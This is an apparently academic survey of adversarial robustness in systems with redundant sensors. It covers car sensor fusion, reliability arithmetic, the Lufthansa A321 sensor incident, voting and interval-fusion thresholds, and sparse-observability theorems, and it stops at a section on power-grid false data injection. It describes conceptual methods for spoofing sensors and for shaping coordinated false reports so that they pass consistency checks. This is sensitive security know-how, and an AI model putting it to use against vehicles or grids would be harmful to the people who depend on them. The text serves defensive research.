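# Adversarial robustness of systems with redundant sensors and information channels

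## Redundant channels and how attacks on them differ from attacks on images

Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep giving correct results when someone deliberately manipulates its inputs. Much of the research on it concerns machine-learning models that take a single input, usually an image, but many systems in practical use take several inputs at once. A self-driving car combines cameras with laser scanners and radar. A ship or an aircraft combines satellite navigation with inertial sensors, which track its own motion. A power grid operator estimates the network's condition from thousands of meters, and some chatbots compose an answer from a set of retrieved documents. Each system's inputs overlap, so a false input may conflict with the true ones. Engineers have long used this overlap to protect against faults. Whether it also helps against an attacker depends on which inputs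 the attacker can change and how the system handles conflicts.

### Channels and fusion in a car

A channel is one source of information that a system reads, such as a sensor, a meter, a data feed or a retrieved document. The channels report on the state, which is the set of true quantities the system has to know, such as the position and speed of the objects around a car. A system has redundancy if it has more channels than it needs to work out the quantity of interest. A channel is compromised if an attacker can change its reports. The total number of channels is p, and the number of compromised channels is k.

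Waymo (2024), a sister company of Google, equipped its sixth-generation robotaxi system with 13 cameras, 6 radars and 4 LiDAR units (LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses). Their fields of view overlap all around the vehicle and reach up to 500 metres. Waymo (2026) announced the start of fully autonomous operation with this system in February 2026. *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion* (Weißenberg, 2026) reports that Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo and most other carmakers combine several types of sensor, and that vehicles of both kinds still fail to recognise unusual situations reliably. Waymo (2026) cites more than 200 million miles of driving as evidence that cameras alone are not enough. But Waymo has already chosen its sensors, and its claim concerns ordinary driving, not attacks.

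Each modality, or physical kind of sensing, measures something different. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on self-driving perception, describes the three main ones. A camera records a flat image, and a neural network draws boxes around the objects in it and gives each box a label and a confidence score. LiDAR returns a cloud of 3D points. Radar emits radio waves to measure distance, direction and speed. It works in fog and rain but has coarser resolution.

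Suppose that a van has stopped 40 metres ahead of the car. LiDAR and radar each measure the distance, and the camera software estimates it from the image. The car therefore has three channels for this distance (p = 3), and in good conditions any one of them would be enough. Counting individual sensors would overstate the redundancy. A Waymo car carries 23 LiDAR, radar and camera sensors, but only some face the van, and the cameras share weaknesses such as poor performance in low light.

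Fusion combines several channels into one estimate or decision, and it can happen at three points. Early fusion joins raw data. The software uses the sensors' known positions to project the LiDAR points onto the camera image, and a single network processes the result. In feature-level fusion, a separate network for each sensor turns its raw data into learned features (arrays of numbers that summarise the data), and the system then joins those features. Late fusion joins finished outputs. The camera software and the LiDAR software each produce a list of objects marked by boxes, and the system treats two boxes as the same object if they overlap by more than a set fraction. The boundaries between these types are not strict. For example, Khan and colleagues count only early and late fusion, and their formula for early fusion joins extracted features.

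Late fusion can help reveal an attack because the system keeps a separate result from each sensor and can detect when LiDAR shows a van where the camera shows an empty road. Early fusion provides no separate results to compare unless the designers add them. In either design, an attacker can also target the rule that combines the sensor data, but few researchers have tried this. Khan and colleagues found that 41 of the 48 studies manipulate raw sensor input, while only 6 deal with attacks at the fusion stage. Sixteen propose defences for multi-sensor systems, often without testing whether fusion would withstand the attack in question.

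### The standard image attack and its critics

The best-studied attack on a machine-learning model starts from a photograph that the model labels correctly. The attacker adds a small change to the pixel values and tries to make the label wrong. Let x be the photograph, y its true label and δ the change. The attacker's problem is then to

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change. In a common version ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any single pixel, so that every pixel may change but none by more than ε. Researchers then report how often the model errs on such pictures. With a small enough ε, a person who looks at the altered picture still sees what it shows. This also makes testing easy, since the altered picture keeps the label of the original.

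Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, inferred the rules for attackers from well over fifty papers on defences and asked what real attacker those rules describe. They sorted attackers by the inputs they may submit. Under the strictest rule, the attacker is given an arbitrary picture and must change it without anyone noticing. Looser rules require only that the attacker preserve the content, avoid suspicion or include some payload, and the loosest allows any input at all. Gilmer and colleagues found plausible cases for every rule except the strictest. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture because their viewers will tolerate it. Spammers compose their images from scratch. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything in front of its face scanner. In their example, the scanner reads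 a depth image as well as an ordinary one, so it already has two channels.

Defence papers often used the example of a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues replied that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. They also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for the model to make an ordinary mistake. Many of the defences they reviewed made such mistakes more frequent, which made this attack easier.

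One experiment used a model that reads handwritten digits and had the best defence then known against small pixel changes. When the attacker could change background pixels freely but had to leave the digit legible, the model classified no images correctly. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the model, and the median number of tries before it erred was six.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, recorded a partial dissent in it. He regards work on small changes as useful basic research, and he argues that security depends less on how many errors a model has than on how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. The paper also covers only the scenarios that its authors could think of in 2018, so it cannot show that no attacker will ever need an invisible change. Its method of starting with what the attacker can actually do still applies to redundant channels.

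### What changes when the input is a set of channels

An attacker on an image may change every number in the input, but only a little. An attacker on a multi-channel system instead seizes k of the p channels and may replace their reports entirely, while the other p − k keep reporting the truth, apart from ordinary noise. If k = 1, this is a single-channel attack. Some channels are harder to seize than others. In the studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, attacks on cameras mostly used altered objects and often needed no inside knowledge of the car's software, whereas attacks on LiDAR and radar tended to need interference with the signal and detailed knowledge of the system. An attacker can also seize several channels without reaching each device separately. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a review of physical attacks on sensors, that electrical interference injected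 through shared wiring can spread to every redundant sensor at once.

A channel under an attacker's control may also contain no true information. The altered photograph still shows its original subject, and a better model could in principle read it correctly. Spoofing, which means feeding a sensor a false signal, can make that impossible. If an attacker replaces the laser echoes from the van with echoes from an empty road, the LiDAR data hold no trace of the van, and no amount of training on LiDAR data will recover it. Only the camera and the radar can correct the error. Jamming, which drowns the true signal in noise, also destroys information, but a channel full of noise is easier to recognise as broken.

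The attacker is therefore no longer held to a pixel bound, but the false reports have to fit physics and the other channels. Suppose that LiDAR, radar and camera put the van at 40, 41 and 39 metres and that the system takes the average, 40. A channel's residual is the difference between its reading and the reading expected from the fused estimate, so the residuals here are 0, 1 and −1 metres. If an attacker makes the LiDAR report 80 metres, the average moves to about 53 and the residuals become roughly 27, −12 and −14. A consistency check raises an alarm when residuals exceed a threshold. The reports must also be consistent over time. If a false object approaches at 10 metres per second, its distance must shrink by one metre between readings a tenth of a second apart, and the radar should show the same speed. In the terms of Gilmer and colleagues, the attacker may submit anything on the seized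 channels, but the result must look unsuspicious, which here means satisfying a set of equations instead of a person. An attacker with enough channels can do this by making several false reports agree on the same false state, which is a coordinated attack.

An attack on an image classifier ends with one answer, but a car steers by its sensors, and its steering changes what they measure next. Xiao and colleagues describe how this feedback can help both attacker and defender. Feedback control smooths out much of the noise that an attacker can inject, and flight controllers are immune to most false oscillations faster than about five per second. Feedback also makes the next reading partly predictable, which makes false readings easier to detect. But slow errors can build up. A gyroscope measures the rate of turn, and the system adds up its readings to get the heading, so a constant error of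 half a degree per second becomes 30 degrees after a minute. Feedback can also turn a false reading into real movement, as when a stabiliser corrects for motion that never happened and shakes the object it is meant to hold still.

A system with redundant channels can raise an alarm, ignore a suspect sensor or fall back to a simpler mode, unlike a classifier that must always name a label. An attacker who wants to cause harm must therefore do so before the system or its operator reacts, while one who only wants to stop a car can try to set off the alarm. The possibility of detection also makes the attacker's knowledge of the defence more important. Gilmer and colleagues observed that the defender has a large advantage if the attacker must move first, because a detector can learn the pattern left by any fixed method of attack. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around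 it, for example by keeping every residual just under the alarm threshold.

Finally, the attacker can alter the world that the channels observe instead of the channels themselves. If someone knocks over a stop sign, the camera, LiDAR and radar all correctly report no sign. No channel is compromised (k = 0), and no channels conflict unless the car also carries a map that marks the sign. Other alterations exploit a single modality. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how black-and-white stripes in a scene can mislead software that estimates distance from camera images, making an obstacle seem nearer or farther than it is. Additional cameras of the same kind would capture the same stripes, but LiDAR measures distance independently by timing its own pulses.

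### Why reliability arithmetic fails against an attacker

The usual case for redundancy is a short calculation. Take three sensors that each fail with probability 0.01, independently of one another, and a voting rule that accepts whatever two of the three agree on. The vote fails if two or three sensors fail:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000297 + 0.000001 = 0.000298.

If each of three sensors fails with probability 0.01, a two-of-three vote fails with probability 0.000298. That is about one failure in 3,400, some 34 times better than a single sensor. The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently, and the 0.01 measures how often wear, weather and chance disable one. An attacker chooses which sensors fail and when. Someone who can seize two of the three raises the probability that the vote fails to nearly 1 during the attack. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity,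 Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, studied a motor controller with this two-of-three rule and described an adversary who makes a majority of channels agree on an unsafe action "at a time of his choosing".

Independence is doubtful even without an attacker. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, call claims of independent failure "hard to justify and rarely (if ever) correct", and they give a formula that shows what such claims leave out. Let Q_A and Q_B be the average probabilities that components A and B fail, and let θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) be their probabilities of failing in a particular situation x. Then

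P(both fail) = Q_A Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance term is positive when the situations that defeat A tend to defeat B as well. If two sensors each fail in one situation out of a hundred and their failures are independent, the joint failure rate is 0.0001. If both fail in the same situation, such as dense fog, the covariance is 0.0099 and the joint rate is 0.01, so the second sensor adds nothing. The averages in the formula also depend on how often each situation occurs, which is up to the attacker during an attack. An attacker who can produce the shared failure situation at will can make both sensors fail, however rare that situation normally is.

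A common cause can make redundant sensors outvote a correct one, as happened on 5 November 2014 to a Lufthansa Airbus A321 with 109 people on board. As it climbed out of Bilbao, ice made two of its three angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, stick at nearly the same value. The flight computers compared each sensor with the average of all three, according to the German air accident bureau (BFU, 2015). This test favours any two sensors that agree. If two report a and the third reports b, the average is (2a + b)/3, so the third sensor is always twice as far from it as the other two, whichever is right. A coordinated attacker would deliberately create the false agreement that the ice created by accident. As the aircraft gained speed, the frozen values came to indicate a stall. When the crew switched off the autopilot, the automatic protection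 pushed the nose down, and the aircraft reached a descent rate of about 4,000 feet per minute. About a minute later, the computers rejected the third sensor, the only one still working. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* gives the loss of height as about 4,000 feet. The pilots regained level flight but had to hold the stick back for most of an hour, until technicians on the ground suggested switching off the unit connected to one of the frozen sensors and they did so. Nobody was hurt.

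Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability is still useful in security because a defender is always uncertain about what attackers will do, and probability is the right tool for uncertainty of any kind, but the quantity in the calculation has to change. Their example is the 13 root servers of the internet's naming system. The servers are close to 13 independent safeguards against fires and floods at separate sites. They multiply the effort by about 13 for an attacker who must break into each building, but add almost nothing against one who finds a software flaw that all of them share.

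Gashi and colleagues do this for their controller by calculating the attacker's effort. Its three channels carry encrypted sensor readings, and the attacker must find the keys of two channels to forge a majority. If all three use the same key, one successful search breaks all three. Separate keys can make the search substantially longer, but they do not fix a weak encryption method. By the same analysis, redundancy helps an attacker who only wants to read the data, because breaking any one channel is enough and each added channel is another to try.

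### Three meanings of "robust"

When applied to a multi-channel system, "robust" can refer to any of three properties. The most demanding is recovery, which means that the system gives the same answer it would have given without the attack. This standard suits a decision such as whether to brake, but a measured quantity can only be recovered up to ordinary noise, because even uncompromised sensors never agree exactly.

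A weaker property is bounded error, which means that an attack can shift the answer by no more than a stated amount, whatever the compromised channels report. If the car's estimate of the distance to the van can be off by at most two metres, the planning software can keep two extra metres of distance. A bound of 30 metres would also be a guarantee, but it would be useless here, so a bound means little until someone compares it with the error the vehicle can tolerate.

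The third property is detection in time to act. The system has to detect that something is wrong while a safe response is still available, even if it cannot determine the true state. The safe response depends on the machine. A car can often slow down and stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and Gashi and colleagues note that even for their motor the safe state depends on the load it moves. The A321's computers detected a disagreement, but they identified the wrong sensor as faulty, and only after the dive had begun.

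A system can have one of these properties (detection, recovery or bounded error) without the others. For example, when two channels conflict, the system can detect that at least one is false but cannot tell which, so it cannot recover the correct output. Each property holds only up to some number of compromised channels, and that number depends on the property. Certified robustness is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change the output, or change it by more than a stated amount. Such a proof can establish recovery or bounded error, but only against attacks within that budget.

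## Theory: how many false channels a system can tolerate

How many false channels a system can tolerate depends on how many channels it has, what each one measures, and whether the system must detect an attack, limit its effect or recover the true state. Computer scientists and control engineers have proved exact limits for many cases, but the proofs use simplified models, so each limit holds only while its model's assumptions do.

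### Voting among identical sensors

Suppose all p sensors measure the same quantity without noise, so every uncompromised sensor reports the true value. If the attacker changes some reports but leaves at least one sensor alone, the reports differ and the system can detect the attack. Detection therefore requires p ≥ k + 1, where k is the number of sensors the attacker can compromise.

To recover the true number, the system can accept the value that a majority of sensors report. This works if the uncompromised sensors outnumber the compromised ones, which means p ≥ 2k + 1. No rule can guarantee the right answer with fewer sensors. If two of four sensors report a van 40 metres ahead and the other two report it at 80, either pair could be the compromised one. The reports are the same in both cases, so a rule that answers correctly in one case is wrong in the other. The same requirement applies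 to any simple vote, including one among retrieved documents.

With noisy sensors, a system may instead take the median, the middle report when all are sorted. In the earlier example, the false LiDAR report moved the average to about 53 metres, but the median of 80, 41 and 39 is 41. If p ≥ 2k + 1, at least k + 1 reports lie at or above the median, and at most k of them are false, so at least one of them is honest. The same is true of the reports at or below the median. The median therefore lies between the lowest and highest honest reports, and its error cannot exceed that of the worst honest sensor.

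### Marzullo's intervals

In *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, Marzullo (1990) replaced each reading with an interval. A thermometer that reads 20 degrees and is accurate to half a degree reports [19.5, 20.5], and the interval of a correct sensor always contains the true value. If at most k of the p intervals are wrong, at least p − k of them contain the true value. The fused interval runs from the smallest to the largest value that at least p − k intervals contain.

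When k = 1, suppose two correct sensors report [9, 11] and [10, 12], and an attacker makes a third report [11.5, 13.5]. At least two intervals contain the values from 10 to 11 and those from 11.5 to 12, so the fused interval is [10, 12]. It contains the true value, but it is twice as wide as [10, 11], where the two correct intervals overlap. The sensors reporting [9, 11] and [11.5, 13.5] cannot both be correct, because their intervals do not overlap, but the system cannot determine which one is false.

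A larger falsification would do less harm. If the third sensor reported [12.1, 14.1], its interval would intersect neither of the others, and the fused interval would shrink to [10, 11]. The system could then reject the third sensor, because a correct interval always intersects the fused one.

In this example, a small shift in the false interval, from [12.1, 14.1] to [12, 14], makes the top of the fused interval jump from 11 to 12. Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo’s Sensor Fusion Interval*, warns that such a jump could pass through the controller and jolt the machine. He describes an alternative by Schmid and Schossmaier, which runs from the (k + 1)-th largest lower end to the (k + 1)-th smallest upper end and gives [10, 12] in both cases. With this method, small changes in the reports cause only small changes in the result, but the interval always encloses Marzullo's and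 is sometimes wider. Rushby used proof-checking software to confirm that Marzullo's interval contains the true value whenever at most k sensors are wrong, so the alternative interval must contain it too.

Containing the truth is of little use if the interval is very wide, so Marzullo also proved limits on its width:

- If fewer than half of the sensors are false (p ≥ 2k + 1), the fused interval is no wider than the (2k + 1)-th narrowest of the reported intervals. With three sensors and k = 1, that is the widest of the three. The example above reaches this limit exactly.
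- If fewer than a third are false (p ≥ 3k + 1), the fused interval is no wider than that of some correct sensor.
- If half or more are false, the attacker can make the fused interval as wide as desired.

The one-third threshold matters when the attacker can also falsify a sensor's stated accuracy. If the third sensor reports [0, 100], its interval contains both honest ones, so the fused interval grows to [9, 12], which is wider than either honest interval. Adding a fourth, honest sensor that reports [10.5, 12.5] narrows the fused interval to [10, 12]. Without a fourth sensor, the system can avoid the problem by rejecting any interval wider than a fixed maximum.

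A system needs much less redundancy to handle sensors that fail obviously. It can drop them and fuse the rest, so it tolerates up to p − 1 such failures. These include jamming that the system recognises, but not spoofing.

### When a source sends different values to different computers

These thresholds assume that every computer receives the same reports. A compromised source with a separate connection to each computer may send them different values, and the computers may then act on different estimates. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, after a thought experiment in which Byzantine generals must agree on a plan while traitors among them send conflicting messages.

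Suppose a sensor sends its reading to computers A and B, which then exchange the readings they received, and at most one of the three devices is false. A receives 10 from the sensor, but B reports receiving 20. Either the sensor sent two different values or B altered the one it received. A must keep 10, because the sensor may be honest. But if the sensor sent 20 to B, B must keep 20 for the same reason, and the two honest computers end up with different values.

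Adding a third computer solves the problem. Each computer then holds three values, one from the sensor and two from the other computers, and takes their median. If the sensor is false, all three computers hold the same three values and reach the same median. If one computer is false, each honest computer still holds two copies of the sensor's true reading. In general, agreement despite k false participants requires at least 3k + 1 participants. *Capacity of Cooperative Fusion in the Presence of Byzantine Sensors* contrasts this with earlier work on a single fusion centre that detects an event, where the probability of error falls exponentially as long as fewer than half of the sensors are false.

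The Brooks–Iyengar algorithm is a compromise for networks in which each computer fuses the reports itself. As in Marzullo's method, each computer finds the regions that at least p − k intervals share. It then averages the midpoints of these regions, giving more weight to regions that more intervals contain. In the example with k = 1, the regions [10, 11] and [11.5, 12] have midpoints 10.5 and 11.75 and equal weight, so the estimate is 11.125, which is just outside the overlap of the honest intervals because of the false sensor.

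*On Precision Bound of Distributed Fault Tolerant Sensor Fusion Algorithms* (Ao, Wang and colleagues, 2015) compares the precision of this algorithm with that of Marzullo's method and Byzantine agreement. Precision here means the largest disagreement between computers that false inputs can cause. It differs from accuracy, since computers that always output zero would agree perfectly but be useless. Temprana Alonso, Shirani and Iyengar (2022) proved an inherent trade-off between small errors and close agreement.

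### Systems that change over time

Most systems in practical use have sensors that measure different things, and their state changes. A position sensor and a speed sensor cannot vote on a single number, but they still check each other, because speed determines how position changes. The standard model describes this with two equations:

x(t + 1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + a(t)

Here x(t) is the state at time t, a list of n numbers. The matrix A describes how the state changes from one step to the next, and C describes what each of the p sensors measures. The list y(t) contains the p sensor reports. The attack a(t) is zero for every uncompromised sensor and can take any value for the others. If the system also steers, its commands are known, so their effect can be subtracted.

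A system is observable if honest reports over several steps determine the state uniquely. This holds exactly when the matrix O, formed by stacking C, CA, CA², …, CAⁿ⁻¹, has rank n. A system is k-sparse observable if it remains observable after losing any k sensors.

*Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) proved that a system without noise can recover its exact state from k attacked sensors if and only if it is 2k-sparse observable. The attacker may change the compromised sensors' reports in any way and at any time, but the set of compromised sensors stays fixed. Detecting k attacked sensors requires only k-sparse observability. *Detection of Sensor Attack and Resilient State Estimation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses this condition for detection and the 2k-sparse condition for correction, and extends both results to a class of nonlinear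 systems.

The number 2k arises because two competing explanations of the same reports can each involve up to k attacked sensors. Suppose that two different states, x and x′, could produce the same reports, each with an attack on at most k sensors. Together the two attacks affect at most 2k sensors. The remaining sensors are unaffected by either attack and report the same values for x and x′, so their reports cannot distinguish the two states. The system is therefore unobservable without the attacked sensors, so it is not 2k-sparse observable.

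The converse follows from an explicit attack. Suppose that removing some 2k sensors makes the system unobservable. Then there are two different states, x and x′, that produce the same readings on the remaining sensors. Split the 2k sensors into groups G and H of k each. If the true state is x, the attacker seizes G and makes it report what it would report under x′. If the true state is x′, the attacker seizes H and makes it report what it would report under x. In both cases G's reports match x′, H's reports match x, and all other reports fit both states, so no algorithm can determine which state is the true one.

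A system therefore cannot guarantee recovery once an attacker controls half of its sensors. If k ≥ p/2, removing 2k sensors leaves none, and a system without sensors is not observable. Longer recordings do not help. Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Sparsity in control problems* by counting unknowns. Over τ steps, p sensors supply pτ equations, but there are n + pτ unknowns because every reading may be falsified. Each extra reading adds one equation and one unknown. Only a limit on the number of attacked sensors makes the problem solvable.

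*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) connects the theorem to error-correcting codes, which add redundant symbols to a message so that a receiver can correct errors. Each sensor's full record over time acts as one symbol, so every possible state produces a codeword of p symbols. Let d be the smallest number of symbols in which any two codewords differ. The code can then detect up to d − 1 false symbols and correct up to half that many, rounded down. A system is k-sparse observable exactly when d is greater than k. Identical sensors form the simplest code, which repeats one symbol p times, so d = p and the thresholds for voting follow as a special case.

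Attackers may also seize actuators, the devices that carry out commands. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) proves that recovery is then possible if and only if a stricter version of observability holds for twice the number of attacked actuators and twice the number of attacked sensors. The one-half limit still applies to sensors, but some systems can recover their state even when every actuator is under attack.

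### Three vehicles with three sensors each

Consider a vehicle on a straight road whose state consists of its position and its velocity. A single position sensor makes this system observable, since two successive positions also give the velocity. A velocity sensor alone does not, because it shows how far the vehicle has moved but not where it started. With three sensors, the result depends on which kinds the vehicle carries:

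| Sensors | Sensors it can lose and stay observable | Detects any single false sensor | Corrects any single false sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 position | any 2 | yes | yes |
| 2 position, 1 velocity | any 1 | yes | no |
| 1 position, 2 velocity | none | no | no |

With three position sensors, the removal of any two leaves one, which is enough. The system is 2-sparse observable and can correct one attack.

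Suppose a system has two position sensors and one velocity sensor. In successive seconds, one position sensor reports 100, 110 and 120 metres and the other reports 105, 115 and 125 metres, while the velocity sensor reports a constant 10 metres per second. The position readings conflict, so the system detects an attack. But both sets of positions advance by 10 metres each second, so the velocity readings are consistent with both and cannot show which is right.

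Only a constant offset on a position sensor prevents the system from identifying the false sensor. If the attacker made one position sensor advance by 11 metres each second, the speed it implied would conflict with the other two sensors. If the attacker falsified the velocity, both position sensors would contradict it. Ballotta and colleagues discuss a general result of this kind. If A has the eigenvalue 1, meaning that some state does not change from one step to the next, the system cannot distinguish constant falsifications from the true state using the reports alone. For this vehicle, the unchanging state is being parked, and a constant offset looks like the same journey started from a different place.

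The example assumes the offset was already present in the first reading. A system that stores the vehicle's position from before the attack could detect a sudden jump of five metres, but it might not detect an offset that grows slowly within the noise.

The third vehicle is worse off because it has only one position sensor, so an attacker can add any constant offset to that sensor's readings without causing a conflict. If the system allows for one false sensor, it therefore cannot rule out any position.

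### With noise, bounded error replaces exact recovery

The theorem guarantees exact recovery because it assumes that the sensors have no noise. With noisy sensors, a small difference between two reports may come from an attack or from chance, so the results for such sensors give a bound on the error instead.

*On Redundant Observability* (Lee, Shim and Eun, 2018) derives a bound on the error, assuming that noise never exceeds a known maximum v. For three identical sensors, the test raises an alarm if any residual exceeds √3 v, or about 1.73 v. If there is no alarm and at least one sensor is honest, the fused estimate lies within 1.73 v of the honest reading, which lies within v of the truth, so the error is at most 2.73 v. With noise of up to one metre, an attacker who avoids the alarm can shift the estimate no more than about 2.7 metres from the truth.

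For sensors of different kinds, the general bound is

(√p + 1) √(p − k) v / ρ,

where ρ measures how well the least informative set of p − k sensors determines the state. Observability requires only that ρ be greater than zero. If ρ is tiny, the bound exists but is useless. Two position readings a tenth of a second apart, each wrong by up to a metre, technically determine a vehicle's speed, but the result may be wrong by 20 metres per second.

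Mishra and colleagues study normally distributed noise. They use Kalman filters, which combine the model's prediction with each new reading, weighting the two by their uncertainty. The algorithm runs these filters on sets of p − k sensors and looks for a set whose readings stay consistent with its own estimate over a long period. Averaged over that period, the error is no larger than that of an ideal estimator that knows which sensors are false and uses the least informative p − k sensors. No method can guarantee a smaller error, because an attacker could make the k most useful sensors output only zeros. With three equally good sensors, one of which may be compromised, the guaranteed accuracy is that of two uncompromised sensors. The guarantee assumes that the attacker cannot predict future noise, and it barely covers short attacks, because the averages need time to settle.

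### The cost of searching for the false sensors

The direct way to find the false sensors is to remove each possible set of k sensors in turn and check whether the rest agree. There are 3 such sets for 3 sensors with k = 1, 15,504 for 20 sensors with k = 5, and about 17 trillion for 100 sensors with k = 10. Verifying in advance that a system is 2k-sparse observable requires a similar search. The general recovery problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to stay fast as the number of sensors grows.

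Ballotta and colleagues describe the most common of several shortcuts, which is to look for the explanation with the smallest total falsification instead of the fewest false sensors. Standard optimisation software solves this version quickly. For identical sensors the result is the median, so the method still tolerates any number of false sensors below half. In other systems it finds the correct state only under conditions stricter than 2k-sparse observability. Showkatbakhsh and colleagues use logic solvers that rule out many sets of sensors at once, which helps in their simulations but does not remove the worst case.

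A fast and exact method exists for some systems. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier algorithm that splits the state into parts that evolve separately. Each sensor estimates the parts it can determine alone, and a majority vote decides the value of each part. The algorithm works if every part has at least 2k + 1 sensors that can each determine it alone. The vehicle with three position sensors meets this condition, but systems that depend on combining different kinds of sensor often do not.

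### Acting safely without knowing the state

Much of the recent work concerns systems with too little redundancy to guarantee recovery. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) proves that the state of a k-sparse observable system can still be narrowed to a finite list of possibilities that includes the true one. For the vehicle with two position sensors and one velocity sensor, the list contains two positions five metres apart. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) examines systems between k-sparse and 2k-sparse observability. It looks for estimates that recur across different subsets of sensors and derives the conditions an attacker must meet to make a false estimate recur. This method often recovers the state, but an attacker who can meet those conditions can still prevent recovery.

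For many purposes a short list of possible states is enough. If one of two possible positions is five metres closer to a wall than the other, the vehicle can brake for the closer one. Tan and colleagues choose commands that keep the system safe for every state on the list. Compiling the list can take too long, so they also calculate a cautious bound that covers all the possible states without finding each one. This saves time but makes the system intervene more than necessary. In *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025), Tan, Ong and colleagues extend the approach to nonlinear systems and test it on a simulated vehicle with some compromised sensors. Their guarantee holds only if a single command is safe for every possible state. It fails if the vehicle would have to swerve left from one possible position and right from the other,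 and has no room to stop.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) applies the 2k condition to learned controllers in mobile phone networks, where a safety monitor depends on measurements that an attacker may falsify. It points out that a safety guarantee can fail abruptly where the accuracy of an estimate would decline only gradually. In practice, a small violation of the theorems' assumptions may therefore remove the whole guarantee.

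### Where the number k comes from

All these results assume that at most k sensors are compromised. The algorithms do not need the exact number, but Shoukry and Tabuada, like the others, assume a known upper limit, which cannot be derived mathematically. Ballotta and colleagues justify a small k on the grounds that the attacker has limited resources and the sensors are physically far apart. That is plausible for meters across a power grid but less so for sensors on one car.

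Setting k too low can be worse than having no correction at all. Suppose a vehicle has three position sensors, its designers assumed k = 1, and an attacker takes control of two sensors and makes them agree. The vote then rejects the only correct sensor, as happened by accident on the Lufthansa A321. A vehicle that stopped at any disagreement, without trying to correct it, would detect this attack. With four position sensors, a system can correct one false sensor by a vote of three to one and raise an alarm when the vote is two to two.

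Setting k too high reduces accuracy. Given the reports [9, 11], [10, 12] and [11.5, 13.5], Marzullo's method returns [10, 12] for k = 1 but [9, 13.5] for k = 2. For k = 0 it returns no interval, because no value lies in all three reports. The empty result proves that k = 0 is too low. However, no such test can prove that k is high enough, because a coordinated attack on enough sensors leaves no conflict between their reports.

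Counting sensors one by one also assumes that compromising one does not help an attacker compromise the next. Suppose a vehicle has five position sensors: three satellite receivers, plus a LiDAR unit and a camera that each compare the surroundings with a map. A simple vote can tolerate two false sensors, but one false satellite signal can mislead all three receivers, which then outvote the LiDAR and the camera.

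The proof of the 2k theorem shows how to correct this count, because it depends only on which sets of sensors an attacker can seize, not on how many sensors each set contains. Recovery is possible if the system remains observable after any two such sets are removed. In the example, an attacker can seize the three receivers, the LiDAR or the camera. Removing any two of these groups leaves one that still gives the position, so the vehicle can recover from an attack on any one group, provided that it counts the three receivers as a single vote. Identifying the groups is difficult, however. If all five sensors shared a software flaw, they would form one group, and no voting method would help.

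The theorems for changing systems also assume that the attacker does not switch sensors during the recording. Showkatbakhsh and colleagues consider this realistic when seizing a new sensor takes a long time compared with the speed of the system. Marzullo addressed the same problem for sensors that fail and then recover. His guarantee requires that no more than k different sensors be false over the whole period in which the system gathers its readings. A remote attacker who has found a flaw shared by several sensors may switch between them within milliseconds, so more than k sensors can be false at some point during one recording even if only one is false at each moment.

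This restriction does not apply to a system whose reports at each moment are enough to determine its state without earlier reports. *Secure Estimation and Attack Isolation for Connected and Automated Driving* (2021) studies vehicles that receive several estimates of the same vehicle's state from their neighbours. It proves that the true state can be recovered if and only if fewer than half of these estimates are false at each moment, even if the false ones change over time.

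## Theory: false data that passes every consistency check

Power grids have far more meters than are needed to determine the grid's state, and engineers have tested the readings for consistency since at least 1970. The test works well against single faulty meters. But an attacker who knows how the readings depend on each other can falsify several of them so that they still agree, which leaves the test's result unchanged.

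### How a grid operator estimates the state

The control centre needs to know the voltage at every bus, which is a junction where lines, generators or customers connect. Most of the research uses a simplified linear model, the DC power flow model, in which the state x is a list of n voltage angles. An angle describes how far the alternating voltage at a bus runs ahead of or behind the voltage at a reference bus. The power on a line is proportional to the difference between the angles at its two ends. The p meters report the power on the lines and the power that enters or leaves the grid at each bus. Their readings z are

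z = Hx + e

Here H is a matrix with p rows and n columns that depends on the layout of the network and the electrical properties of its lines, and e is the meters' noise. Because of the noise, no state fits all the readings exactly, so the control centre calculates the state x̂ that fits best:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

The matrix W gives more weight to more accurate meters. The consistency check compares the norm of the residuals z − Hx̂, written ‖z − Hx̂‖ (the square root of the sum of their squares), with a threshold τ. If the noise is normally distributed, the operator can calculate the τ that gives a chosen rate of false alarms.

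After an alarm, the usual method removes the meter with the largest residual and repeats the calculation. This finds isolated faults, but when several errors are related, a correct meter can have the largest residual. Engineers developed more elaborate methods for such cases, and these seemed to cover attacks as well. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) points out that they all rely on the same alarm and shows how an attacker can avoid setting it off.

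### An attack that leaves the residual unchanged

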